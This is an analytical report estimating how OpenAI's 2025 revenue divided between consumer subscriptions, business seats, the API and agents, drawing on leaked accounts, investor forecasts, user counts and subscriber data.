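SoftBank's payments are a small share of OpenAI's total revenue but a large share of its revenue from organisations. The executives' statements imply that enterprise customers brought in about 31% of revenue in 2025, or roughly $4 billion. If that figure includes SoftBank, which is also an investor, SoftBank supplied more than a fifth of enterprise revenue, and excluding its payments lowers enterprise's share to about 26%. If the executives left SoftBank out, adding it raises enterprise's share of the audited total to about 36%. No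 other single item in the accounts is known to change the revenue split as much.

SoftBank's payments don't show how enterprise revenue splits between workplace seats and the API, because SoftBank could have bought ChatGPT accounts for its employees, API usage for its software, or a larger package that included both.

### What the published figures leave out

Zitron published one revenue figure for each year, with no breakdown by product, type of customer, country or quarter. He also did not publish deferred revenue, the money customers have paid for services OpenAI has yet to deliver. That figure would have helped in estimating workplace seats, since employers often pay for a year in advance.

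He said that the documents were detailed and that he intended to publish more within a month. Neither he nor the Financial Times appears to have published a breakdown of revenue by product since. The newspaper's own reporting added the monthly revenue figure and explained an unusual charge in the accounts. In November, *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) listed his work from the previous few months, including articles on AI debt, Nvidia, Oracle and venture capital, but no second article on OpenAI's accounts. In late October, Forlini was still relying on leaks and executives' comments to describe OpenAI's revenue growth.

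The full documents may well contain a breakdown of revenue. American accounting rules require listed companies to divide their revenue into categories in the notes to their accounts, though private companies can give less detail. Friar told the Associated Press in April 2026 that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue as a listed company would have to (Fortune, 2026). But companies have some freedom to choose the categories, so OpenAI could divide its revenue into consumer and enterprise, as its executives do, without disclosing how much comes from the API.

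### The stock-market filing

OpenAI's prospectus is the most likely source of a better answer. On 8 June 2026, a week before Zitron's report, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not decided when to list, it added, and "it may be a while".

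In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that concern about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and names no source for the date, but the date is consistent with Altman's remarks and with Forlini's expectation of a prospectus sometime in 2027.

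The prospectus could appear fairly late, because a company that files confidentially need not publish its documents until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. But even a prospectus with accounts for 2026 would still cover 2025 and 2024, because a company of OpenAI's size must normally include three years of audited results.

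## What investor documents say about each product

Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, the only dollar figures for individual products come from documents it has shown investors. The Information obtained these documents, and other outlets, mainly The Decoder, have repeated the figures. Most of the 2025 figures are forecasts OpenAI made during the year. The main exception is a result from February 2026, which put revenue from ChatGPT Enterprise and other sales to businesses at about $2 billion. Combining that result with the forecasts gives roughly $8 billion from consumers and $5 billion from businesses, although a split of $9 billion and $4 billion is at least as likely.

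### Two forecasts for 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion for the year, including almost $10 billion from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A table in the article lists about $2 billion from the API and about $1 billion from "agents", a new kind of product. This forecast replaced one from early in the year, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. The two articles give different breakdowns of OpenAI's 2024 revenue by product.

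| | 2024, in the early-2025 article | 2024, in the September article | 2025, early forecast | 2025, September forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| API | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Agents | – | – | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $4 billion | $4 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |

All of these numbers are approximate. The early forecast for 2025 was about $12.7 billion, roughly $300 million below the September total. The audited total for 2024 was $3.7 billion.

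Between the two forecasts, OpenAI raised its estimate for ChatGPT by about $2 billion, lowered its estimate for agents by the same amount and left its API estimate unchanged. The total therefore hardly changed, and even the early forecast was within 3% of the $13.07 billion in the accounts. But if the September figures are right, the early forecast's errors for ChatGPT and agents cancelled out. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the figures for each product were accurate.

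The September forecast deserves more trust than the early one because much of the year was already over. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, reported revenue of $4.3 billion for the first six months. Adding about $1 billion each for July and August gives about $6.3 billion, roughly half of what OpenAI expected for the year. If OpenAI had its August results when it made the forecast, it had to predict only the remaining half.

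If the API met its 2025 forecast of $2 billion, its revenue either doubled or quadrupled that year, depending on which 2024 figure is right. The Information had reported that the API reached an annualized $1 billion in March 2024, triple its level in mid-2023. If it had stayed at that level, it would have earned close to $1 billion in 2024, which matches the September article.

Friar's October 2024 estimate that roughly 75% of revenue came from consumer subscriptions fits the lower figure better. If that share held for the whole year, the API and workplace seats together brought in only about $0.9 billion. The two articles' figures may be the same number rounded differently. For example, API revenue of $0.7 billion rounds to $0.5 billion to the nearest half-billion and to $1 billion to the nearest billion.

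### What "agents" meant

TipRanks' *OpenAI forecasts revenue topping $125B in 2029*, which relays The Information's report, describes agents as AI software that can act on behalf of customers. OpenAI already had an agent called Operator but expected most of the revenue to come from products it had yet to launch. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for an agent. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Eyes 'PhD-level' AI Agents Priced At $20,000 Per Month* reported that the most expensive would support PhD-level research and that OpenAI had not disclosed a launch date or target customers.

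To make $3 billion in the first year, OpenAI would have needed customers to pay for 12,500 agents at $20,000 a month, or 125,000 at $2,000, for all twelve months. A product without a launch date seems unlikely to have found that many ordinary buyers, so the forecast probably relied on one very large customer.

SoftBank was the obvious candidate for the $3 billion in the forecast, as it had promised to spend that much each year on OpenAI's products. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, commenting on a report in The Information about OpenAI's growing reliance on SoftBank, wrote that OpenAI expected a third of its revenue in the coming year to come from SoftBank. A third of the $12.7 billion total would be $4.2 billion, well above what SoftBank had promised, but a third of the $9 billion in expected growth is $3 billion. Siegler probably mistook a share of the growth for a share of the total.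 If so, OpenAI was counting on SoftBank's full $3 billion in 2025.

In its announcement of the deal, SoftBank Group (2025) said it would use "Cristal intelligence", a system of agents built around each company's own data and software, and would also give ChatGPT Enterprise to employees across the group. The Decoder's description of the $3 billion as spending on agent products was therefore too narrow, and OpenAI might have counted the ChatGPT Enterprise accounts as ChatGPT revenue, not agent revenue.

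SoftBank (2025) did not announce the launch of the planned joint venture until November. SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms company, was going to use the agent product, by then spelled "Crystal intelligence", internally before helping clients adopt it. In February 2026, SoftBank (2026) was still working toward a rollout to Japanese companies that year, so sales to those companies can have added little or nothing to OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

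According to Zitron, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025. By September, OpenAI's forecast for agent revenue had fallen from $3 billion to $1 billion, which is close to what SoftBank paid, and the payments may explain the drop. They could have made up most of the agents figure, but nobody outside the two companies knows how the money was split between agents and ChatGPT seats.

OpenAI may also have reclassified some agent revenue as ChatGPT revenue. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reported that the company was considering building agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately. Subscriptions bought to use an agent would then count as ChatGPT revenue. This could explain part of the $2 billion that moved from agents to ChatGPT between the two forecasts, but probably not all of it, because The Information reported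 that ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier.

### The results reported in February 2026

OpenAI brought in $13.1 billion in 2025, $100 million more than it had forecast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. This matches the audited total that leaked four months later. The article also reports $2 billion in revenue from "ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B" (business-to-business), which presumably includes Business and Edu seats as well as Enterprise. It calls consumers the biggest source of revenue but gives no 2025 result for them or for the API, so the API figure of about $2 billion remains a forecast.

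Since the API forecast and the business result are both about $2 billion, they could be mistaken for the same revenue. The Decoder's account of OpenAI's plans for 2030 suggests that they are separate:

| Source of revenue | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Consumer business | $150 billion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B | $70 billion |
| API | $47.5 billion |
| Hardware and other new products | $15 billion |
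| Sum | $282.5 billion |

The sum agrees with the total in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), which came from a different source, a person familiar with the matter. If the $70 billion already included the API, the categories would add up to only $235 billion, leaving at least $45 billion unexplained. Advertising could conceivably supply that much. In September OpenAI was forecasting about $60 billion in 2030 from free users and new products, and The Decoder's February article doesn't say whether the $150 billion from consumers includes advertising. The match is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the API is separate.

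It is fairly safe to treat the $2 billion as excluding the API. If it had included the API, organisations would have supplied only about 15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, or 23% with another $1 billion from agents. An OpenAI executive put the enterprise share at roughly 30% in September, and it was rising. The Information's February report also lists ChatGPT subscriptions and AI models as separate sources of sales.

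It is less clear whether "ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B" excludes agents. "B2B" is broad enough to cover an agent that SoftBank bought for its staff. OpenAI's September forecast had a separate category for agents, but The Decoder's February article doesn't mention one. OpenAI may have stopped reporting agents separately and moved them into this category.

### A split between consumers and businesses

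The September forecast and the February result can be combined to estimate how much revenue came from consumers. The forecasts have no separate category for workplace seats, so those seats must be part of the almost $10 billion from ChatGPT. Taking away the $2 billion of business sales leaves the consumer plans:

consumers = ChatGPT − workplace seats = $10 billion − $2 billion = $8 billion

businesses = workplace seats + API + agents = $2 billion + $2 billion + $1 billion = $5 billion

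By this estimate, consumers supplied 62% of 2025 revenue and businesses 38%. OpenAI has not published either figure. Both combine one result with three forecasts and assume that ChatGPT, the API and agents all matched OpenAI's September expectations.

An enterprise share of 38% for 2025 is rather high compared with Friar's 60-40 split for the start of 2026, because the enterprise share should have been lower over the whole of 2025 than at its end.

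About a third of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came in the first half of the year and two-thirds in the second. If the enterprise share was about 28% in the first half, between the 25% implied by Friar's remark in October 2024 and the 30% of September 2025, it would have had to average about 43% in the second half for business revenue to reach $5 billion for the year. That's more than the 40% of late December, when the share was at its highest. If business revenue was $4 billion, the second-half average would be about 32%, which fits the executives' statements much better.

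The $5 billion could be right if the executives left SoftBank out of their split. Adding SoftBank's payments to the enterprise revenue implied by their statements gives about 36% of the audited total, or $4.7 billion. Most of the revenue in the agents category would then have come from SoftBank, and the two methods would nearly agree. But if the executives included SoftBank with other enterprise customers, $4 billion is the better estimate.

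Global Trade Magazine's *OpenAI Hits $13B Revenue, Fueled by Consumer Subscriptions* (2025) seems to support the lower business figure. Citing the Financial Times, it reported in October that consumers supplied 70% of about $13 billion in annual revenue, or about $9.1 billion. An OpenAI executive gave the same percentage at the Goldman Sachs conference a month earlier, so it may not be independent evidence. The article also says these consumers pay $20 a month, which leaves out the Pro and Go plans.

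### How far the estimate could be wrong

The table below shows how the split changes if some of the assumptions are wrong. It keeps the total at $13 billion because that is the only number the accounts confirm. If agents brought in less than OpenAI forecast, something else must have brought in more.

| Assumption | Consumers | Businesses | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every September forecast was right | $8 billion | $5 billion | 38% |
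| Agents earned nothing, and the API earned $1 billion more than forecast | $8 billion | $5 billion | 38% |
| Agents earned nothing, and consumer plans earned $1 billion more than forecast | $9 billion | $4 billion | 31% |
| Agents earned $1 billion, but the $2 billion of business sales already includes it | $9 billion | $4 billion | 31% |
| The $2 billion of business sales already includes the API | $10 billion | $3 billion | 23% |

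The last case is the least likely, for the reasons given above. In the others, a failure of the agents business would not by itself change the split, because the effect depends on which product made up the difference. There is some reason to think the API did. The Decoder's February article says OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice in 2025 because demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded its expectations. But the article doesn't say how much of the extra demand came from the API, and much of the demand for ChatGPT comes from people who pay nothing.

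Any agents OpenAI sold to individuals would also move revenue to the consumer side. The first row counts all $1 billion as business revenue, which is reasonable if most of it came from SoftBank. If a quarter came from consumers, the split would be $8.25 billion to $4.75 billion.

Rounding makes these figures less precise than they look. "Almost $10 billion" could mean about $9.5 billion to $10 billion, and a result of $2 billion could mean $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Even if every assumption behind the first row is right, consumer revenue could therefore be between $7 billion and $8.5 billion, or 54% to 65% of the total. Rounding affects estimates for small products most, since an error of $500 million is about 4% of OpenAI's revenue but a quarter of a $2 billion API business.

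Second-hand reporting is another problem, and a comparison of two outlets shows how large the errors can be. EMARKETER reported that between the two forecasts OpenAI cut its expected API revenue over five years by $5 billion and its expected agent revenue by $26 billion. The Decoder's tables for 2025 to 2029 give very different results:

| | Early forecast, five-year sum | September forecast, five-year sum | Cut according to The Decoder's tables | Cut according to EMARKETER |
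|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | $61 billion | $45 billion | $16 billion | $5 billion |
| Agents | $65 billion | $51 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |
| Both | $126 billion | $96 billion | $30 billion | $31 billion |

The two outlets agree almost exactly on the combined cut but not on how it divides between the API and agents. Both relied on The Information, so at least one probably made a mistake, unless they were counting different years. The Decoder may have read its numbers off a chart and misjudged where the API ended and agents began. Its September article gives the 2025 figure for ChatGPT in the text but the figures for the API and agents only in the table.

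A similar error in the 2025 column would have little effect on the split between consumer and business revenue, since the API and agents both count as business revenue, but it would greatly affect the API figure. The forecasts are much stronger evidence for about $3 billion from the API and agents together than for $2 billion from the API alone.

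## Weekly and daily user counts

In her January 2026 post, Friar wrote that OpenAI's weekly and daily active users "continue to produce all-time highs", but she gave no numbers. The figures OpenAI released elsewhere support her claim about weekly users. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and probably about 860 million a year later. But growth had slowed sharply by the time she wrote, and OpenAI had just missed its target of a billion. OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure for daily users.

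### The weekly series

| Date | Weekly users | Months since previous figure | Users added per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | 300 million | – | – | – |
| Late February 2025 | 400 million | 2.6 | 38 million | 11.7% |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 1.3 | 77 million | 18.7% |
| End of July 2025 | 700 million | 4.0 | 50 million | 8.8% |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 2.2 | 45 million | 6.3% |
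| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 4.7 | 21 million | 2.5% |
| End of July 2026 | About 1 billion | 5.1 | 20 million | 2.1% |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 2.0 | 100 million | 9.5% |

Most of these figures come from Altman or from OpenAI's announcements, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) collects several of them. The last column gives the steady monthly rate that would carry ChatGPT from one figure to the next. For the winter of 2025–26, the calculation is:

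(900 ÷ 800)^(1 ÷ 4.7) − 1 = 2.5% a month

ChatGPT was growing by almost 9% a month between April and July 2025, so its growth rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. Friar's sentence would have been true at either rate, because any increase in the total sets a new record.

The exact rates are unreliable, because OpenAI announces round numbers and chooses when to announce them. If ChatGPT already had 820 million users in early October, for example, it grew 2% a month over the winter. But no plausible rounding would raise the winter rate to the 6% a month of late summer.

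The jump at the end of the series is harder to explain. ChatGPT took five months to grow from 900 million users to about a billion, then apparently added another 200 million in two months. Growth may have sped up over the summer, or OpenAI may have changed what it counts. On 31 July it announced "more than one billion active users" without stating a period, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the figure covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, including Codex. But including those other products could not explain much of the jump, because OpenAI put the combined weekly users of Codex and its ChatGPT Work product at just over 35 million in September, according to the marketing company Airefs (2026). This uncertainty doesn't affect the figures for 2025.

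### The target of one billion

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that it had missed this target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In July, The Information gave the same target and deadline, citing information that OpenAI had shared internally, and reported that ChatGPT was only then about to reach a billion. The two reports may share sources, but OpenAI was still announcing 900 million weekly users in late February, so there is little doubt that it missed the target.

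If ChatGPT's user count grew steadily between the October and February figures, it was about 860 million on 31 December, 14% below the target, and about 870 million on 18 January, when Friar published her post.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in early October. To reach the target of a billion by the end of December, it had to grow by about 8% a month, slightly less than its rate from April to July. At the late-summer rate of 6.3% a month, it would have reached about 950 million. Growth therefore had to speed up again in the autumn, but it slowed.

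Reports of "a billion users" in June 2026 referred to monthly users of the ChatGPT app, not weekly users. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) relayed an estimate by Sensor Tower, an outside firm that measures app use, of how many people used the app at least once in a month. A monthly count is higher than a weekly count for the same app because it includes people who skip some weeks.

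### What an active-user count measures

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as someone who has sent a message in the previous seven days, so just reading an old conversation doesn't count. The analysis leaves out users under 18, whom the headline totals presumably include.

OpenAI counts accounts and browsers as a stand-in for people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes the method, citing a footnote in a 2025 research paper by OpenAI staff and academics. OpenAI counted logged-in users by their login details and logged-out visitors by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts under different email addresses counted as two users, as did someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. Logged-out visitors could also be counted again after deleting their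 cookies. A family sharing one login would count as a single user, but the researchers acknowledged that their method could overstate the number of people.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable estimate of how much duplicates inflate the user counts. If duplicates were a constant share of the count, every total would be too high but the growth rates would be unaffected. A change in the counting method would be a bigger problem because it would distort the growth rates too. Radar Digital notes that it is unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures. If it began partway through the period in the table, some of the growth shown came from the new definition.

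### Daily users

A daily count includes only the people who used ChatGPT on a given day, so it is lower than the weekly count unless every user comes back every day. If seven people each use ChatGPT once a week, on different days, the weekly count is seven and the daily count is one.

The average daily count must therefore lie between one-seventh of the weekly count and the whole of it. With about 870 million weekly users in mid-January 2026, ChatGPT had somewhere between 124 million and 870 million daily users. The ratio of the two counts would show how often people come back:

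average days of use per week = 7 × daily users ÷ weekly users

Without a daily figure, that ratio is unknown. Friar's claim about daily users also adds less than it seems to, because the daily count normally rises with the weekly count unless people start using the product less often.

Message counts aren't enough to work out the number of daily users, because they fit more than one believable figure. In July 2025, users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 for each of the 700 million weekly users. If the average person used ChatGPT on three days a week, there were 300 million daily users sending almost nine messages each a day, while an average of five days would mean 500 million sending about five each.

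### The 2025 study of ChatGPT use

The message and user counts for July 2025 come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers worked at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard and had direct access to OpenAI's data, which makes the paper much better evidence on usage than surveys that rely on people's memory.

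Chatterji and colleagues tracked the growth of ChatGPT's consumer plans from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. To find out what people used it for, they took a random sample of messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified the messages, including by whether each was for paid work, so no human had to read them. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from about 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million conversations, but that figure probably refers to messages.

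The share of messages unrelated to work rose from about 53% in June 2024 to 72.2% in June 2025, as Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, reported. Over the same year, total messages rose from 451 million a day to more than 2.6 billion. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that work use was growing quickly too:

| | June 2024, messages a day | June 2025, messages a day | Growth |
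|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 210 million | 720 million | 3.4-fold |
| Other uses | 240 million | 1.9 billion | 7.9-fold |
| All messages | 451 million | 2.6 billion | 5.8-fold |

These figures leave out Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, so they understate how much people used ChatGPT for work. The sample also covers only logged-in adults, while the count of 700 million users includes people who were not logged in.

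The study supports the suspicion that consumer revenue includes a good deal of spending on work. More than a quarter of messages on consumer plans, including the free one, were for paid work in June 2025. Most of the people sending messages were on the free plan, so this figure doesn't measure work's share of revenue. People who use ChatGPT for their jobs are probably more willing to pay for it, in which case work would account for more than a quarter of consumer subscription revenue.

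Work has a larger share in later data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a worldwide figure of 37.3%, taken from OpenAI Signals, a continuing release of usage data. Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans from July 2024, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). If the 37.3% is for a recent month, the move away from work has reversed since mid-2025. But it could be an average over a longer period, so it is weak evidence of a change.

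Orland also noticed that for three months from June 2025, daily messages from people who had joined by the end of March stayed about the same, and all the growth in total use came from people who had joined since April. Further growth therefore depended on attracting new users, and the weekly series shows that ChatGPT was about to attract them more slowly.

### The EU declarations

OpenAI also publishes user numbers because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to. Search engines must publish their average monthly EU users at least once every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Those with 45 million or more can face stricter rules. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

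| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Growth over previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | – |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 17% |

The earliest two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. These figures cover only ChatGPT's online search features, so they exclude anyone who used ChatGPT without searching the web. Search launched in October 2024, and much of the early growth must have come from existing users starting to use it.

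OpenAI says it calculated the latest figure only to comply with the law and warns against using it for other purposes. The 185.6 million is not directly comparable with the worldwide weekly total, because the two differ in region, period and product. Growth rates are a safer comparison. Assuming steady growth between the announced figures, the worldwide weekly average over the same six-month periods rose by 33% in the period to March 2026 and 17% in the period to September 2026, compared with 32% and 17% for the EU figures.

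The close match is partly luck, but it suggests the slowdown was real and not a result of when OpenAI chose to announce its milestones. It is of little use for judging the jump to 1.2 billion. If worldwide users had kept growing at the slower rate through August and September 2026, the last increase would have been 14% instead of 17%, and the EU figures are too rough to confirm a difference that small.

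### What user records imply for revenue

Most users pay nothing. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers in March 2026, about one for every 18 weekly users, according to its funding announcement. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025, so a new free user added to OpenAI's costs and to the record user counts Friar reported, but brought in no revenue. If a million existing users upgraded to Plus, they would add $240 million a year without changing the user count.

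New users may also have been less likely to pay than earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues found faster growth in lower-income countries, where $20 a month is a much larger expense. Logged-out visitors can't be on a paid plan because a subscription requires an account.

OpenAI ended 2025 about 14% below its target for weekly users, but its revenue slightly exceeded its forecast. In early 2026, ChatGPT passed 900 million users, but OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets because Anthropic was gaining customers in coding and among businesses, The Wall Street Journal reported. By December 2026, Brockman was telling employees to prioritize a measure of the present value of future revenue, which made the number of active users less central, according to a Bloomberg report that Radar Digital cites.

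User growth is a particularly poor guide to enterprise revenue. The executives' shares imply that the enterprise run rate rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion, while weekly users did not quite triple. Consumer revenue stayed much closer to the number of users:

| Date | Weekly users | Consumer run rate | Consumer revenue per weekly user, annualized |
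|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion | $14 to $15 |
| Early September 2025 | About 750 million | $9.1 billion | $12 |
| End of 2025 | About 860 million | $12 billion | $14 |

Over the whole year, users and consumer revenue grew at about the same pace, so consumer revenue per user hardly changed. But over the last four months, users rose by about 15% and the consumer run rate by about 32%, although the second figure is uncertain because it relies on rounded shares. If revenue did grow faster than users, a larger proportion of users must have been paying, or paying users must have been spending more.

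## Consumer subscriptions estimated from subscribers, prices and app sales

OpenAI's forecasts and reported business sales imply that consumer plans brought in about $8 billion in 2025. Counts of paying subscribers suggest that an average of about 30 million people were on Plus or Pro during the year, which comes to about $7.7 billion at list prices. Data from app stores and bank cards come from outside OpenAI, but neither covers all of its consumer sales.

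### Paying subscribers and their share of users

| Date | Paying consumer subscribers | Weekly users | Paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 10 million | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 15.5 million | About 330 million | 4.7% |
| End of March 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% |
| End of 2025 | About 47.5 million | About 860 million | 5.5% |
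| Late February 2026 | More than 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% |

The user figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 assume steady growth between OpenAI's announcements. The first subscriber count comes from a New York Times report on OpenAI documents, quoted by Willison (2024). The next two come from The Information, as reported in GuruFocus' *ChatGPT Crosses 20M Paid Users, OpenAI Poised for Record Growth* (2025). The July count, which covers Plus and Pro, appears in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025).

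*OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (Zitron, 2026) gives The Information's figures of 44 million Plus and 3 million Go subscribers at the end of 2025. The table also includes roughly half a million Pro subscribers. OpenAI published only the last count in the table, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

The 44 million figure is labeled only "2025", but it must be a count from near the end of the year. If Plus had averaged 44 million subscribers over the year, it alone would have brought in $10.6 billion, more than OpenAI expected from all of ChatGPT, including workplace seats.

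The share of ChatGPT users who paid fell in early 2025 because the number of free users grew faster than the number of paying ones. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reaches new growth milestones and runs into capacity issues* reported a drop from 5% to 4%. The share recovered over the rest of the year as subscribers grew faster than total users, which helps explain why consumer revenue per user rose in the last few months of 2025.

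Some reports misstate the share of weekly users who subscribe because they combine figures from different dates. Sherwood News' *OpenAI eyes 220 million paid subscribers by 2030, The Information reports* compares the 35 million subscribers OpenAI had in July with the 800 million weekly users it had by the autumn, which would make the share 4.4%. OpenAI probably had about 39 million subscribers by early October, or 4.9% of weekly users.

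The newest count is not comparable with the others because it includes business plans, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026. In February it had reported 9 million paying business users separately. Adding them to the 50 million consumers gives 59 million, so the total grew by about 70% in nine months rather than doubling.

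### Multiplying subscribers by price

A year of Plus at $20 a month costs $240, so the simplest test is a single division:

$8 billion ÷ $240 = 33.3 million subscribers

That many people, on average, would have had to pay for Plus throughout 2025. If subscribers grew by the same number each month from the end of March to the end of July, there were about 31 million in the middle of the year. The $8 billion therefore looks about right, perhaps slightly high.

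A better estimate uses all the subscriber counts. The table below is based on straight-line growth between counts and a price of $20 a month for every subscriber. It leaves out ChatGPT Go.

| Period in 2025 | Plus and Pro subscribers | Average | Revenue at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 15.5 million to 20 million | 17.8 million | $1.1 billion |
| April to July | 20 million to 35 million | 27.5 million | $2.2 billion |
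| August to December | 35 million to 44.5 million | 39.8 million | $4.0 billion |
| Full year | | 30.2 million | $7.2 billion |

The exact dates of the subscriber counts and the pattern of growth between them make little difference to the estimate. If the July count was from the middle of the month, the estimate rises by about $0.1 billion. Subscriptions probably grew faster in April than the constant rate assumed here, because OpenAI had just released a very popular image generator. If half of the 15 million people who subscribed between April and July did so by the end of April, the estimate would rise by about $0.15 billion.

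The estimate could also be too high, because the reports of 15.5 million and 20 million "paid subscribers" may include Team accounts. Removing about 2 million of those accounts from the early counts would lower the year's estimated revenue by about $0.2 billion.

In April 2025 several outlets also reported that ChatGPT was bringing in at least $415 million a month, up from $333 million at the end of 2024. This figure was probably calculated from the number of subscribers, not measured separately. AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025) calls it a rough estimate that leaves out enterprise plans and Pro, and $415 million is what 20.75 million people would pay at $20 each. GuruFocus attributes the figures to a company spokesperson, who may have supplied only the subscriber count. The 30% in AIN's headline is also the growth in subscribers, while the two revenue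 figures differ by 25%.

### Pro, Go and the average payment

Even a few Pro subscribers raise the average payment noticeably. The best direct evidence comes from Earnest Analytics, a firm that studies consumers' card transactions. In Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* (2025), Pro accounts for 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers and nearly 5.8% of its consumer sales on 1 January 2025, a month after the plan's launch. If 0.7% of subscribers pay $200 and the rest pay $20, the average is:

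0.7% × $200 + 99.3% × $20 = $21.26 a month

Applying that average to the whole year raises the estimate from $7.2 billion to $7.7 billion. But Pro was only a month old when Earnest Analytics measured its share, which may have grown as OpenAI added tools such as Deep Research.

OpenAI's own forecasts limit how large Pro's share of subscribers could have been in 2025. Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI expected the number of Pro users to double in 2026 and still be less than 1% of 122 million consumer subscribers. So there were fewer than about 610,000 Pro users in 2025, or 1.3% of consumer subscribers. If Pro's share had been 1.3% all year, consumer revenue would have been about $8.1 billion.

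ChatGPT Go hardly affects the 2025 figure. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026) puts Go at 7% of paying subscribers in 2025, which fits Zitron's figure of 3 million. If Go grew steadily from zero in mid-August to 3 million subscribers at the end of December, and everyone paid $5 a month, it brought in about $35 million. The true amount would be smaller if OpenAI counted people on the free one-year offer in India as subscribers.

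Refunds, free trials and discounts also lower the estimate, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured them. Sales tax could matter more. Prices in Europe and Japan usually include tax, which OpenAI has to pass on to governments, while American prices normally exclude it. If 60% of payments come from outside the US and include tax at an average rate of 15%, tax makes up about 8% of what customers pay, or $0.6 billion. This applies only if OpenAI charges the equivalent of $20 with tax included, since a higher local price could cancel out the effect.

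### How many subscribers stay

The counts already allow for people who cancel, so retention doesn't change the revenue estimate directly. It does show how many new subscribers OpenAI needed in order to grow. Three measurements are available, all from outside OpenAI:

- In Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, more than 89% of paying customers still paid after one quarter and 74% after three.
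- PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* relays a Wall Street Journal report from January 2025, also based on Earnest Analytics' data, that Plus kept 71% of its subscribers after six months.
- YipitData, which collects emailed receipts from a panel of Americans, followed people who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. In YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, 80.4% were still active six months later, or 72.5% of those who also paid for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

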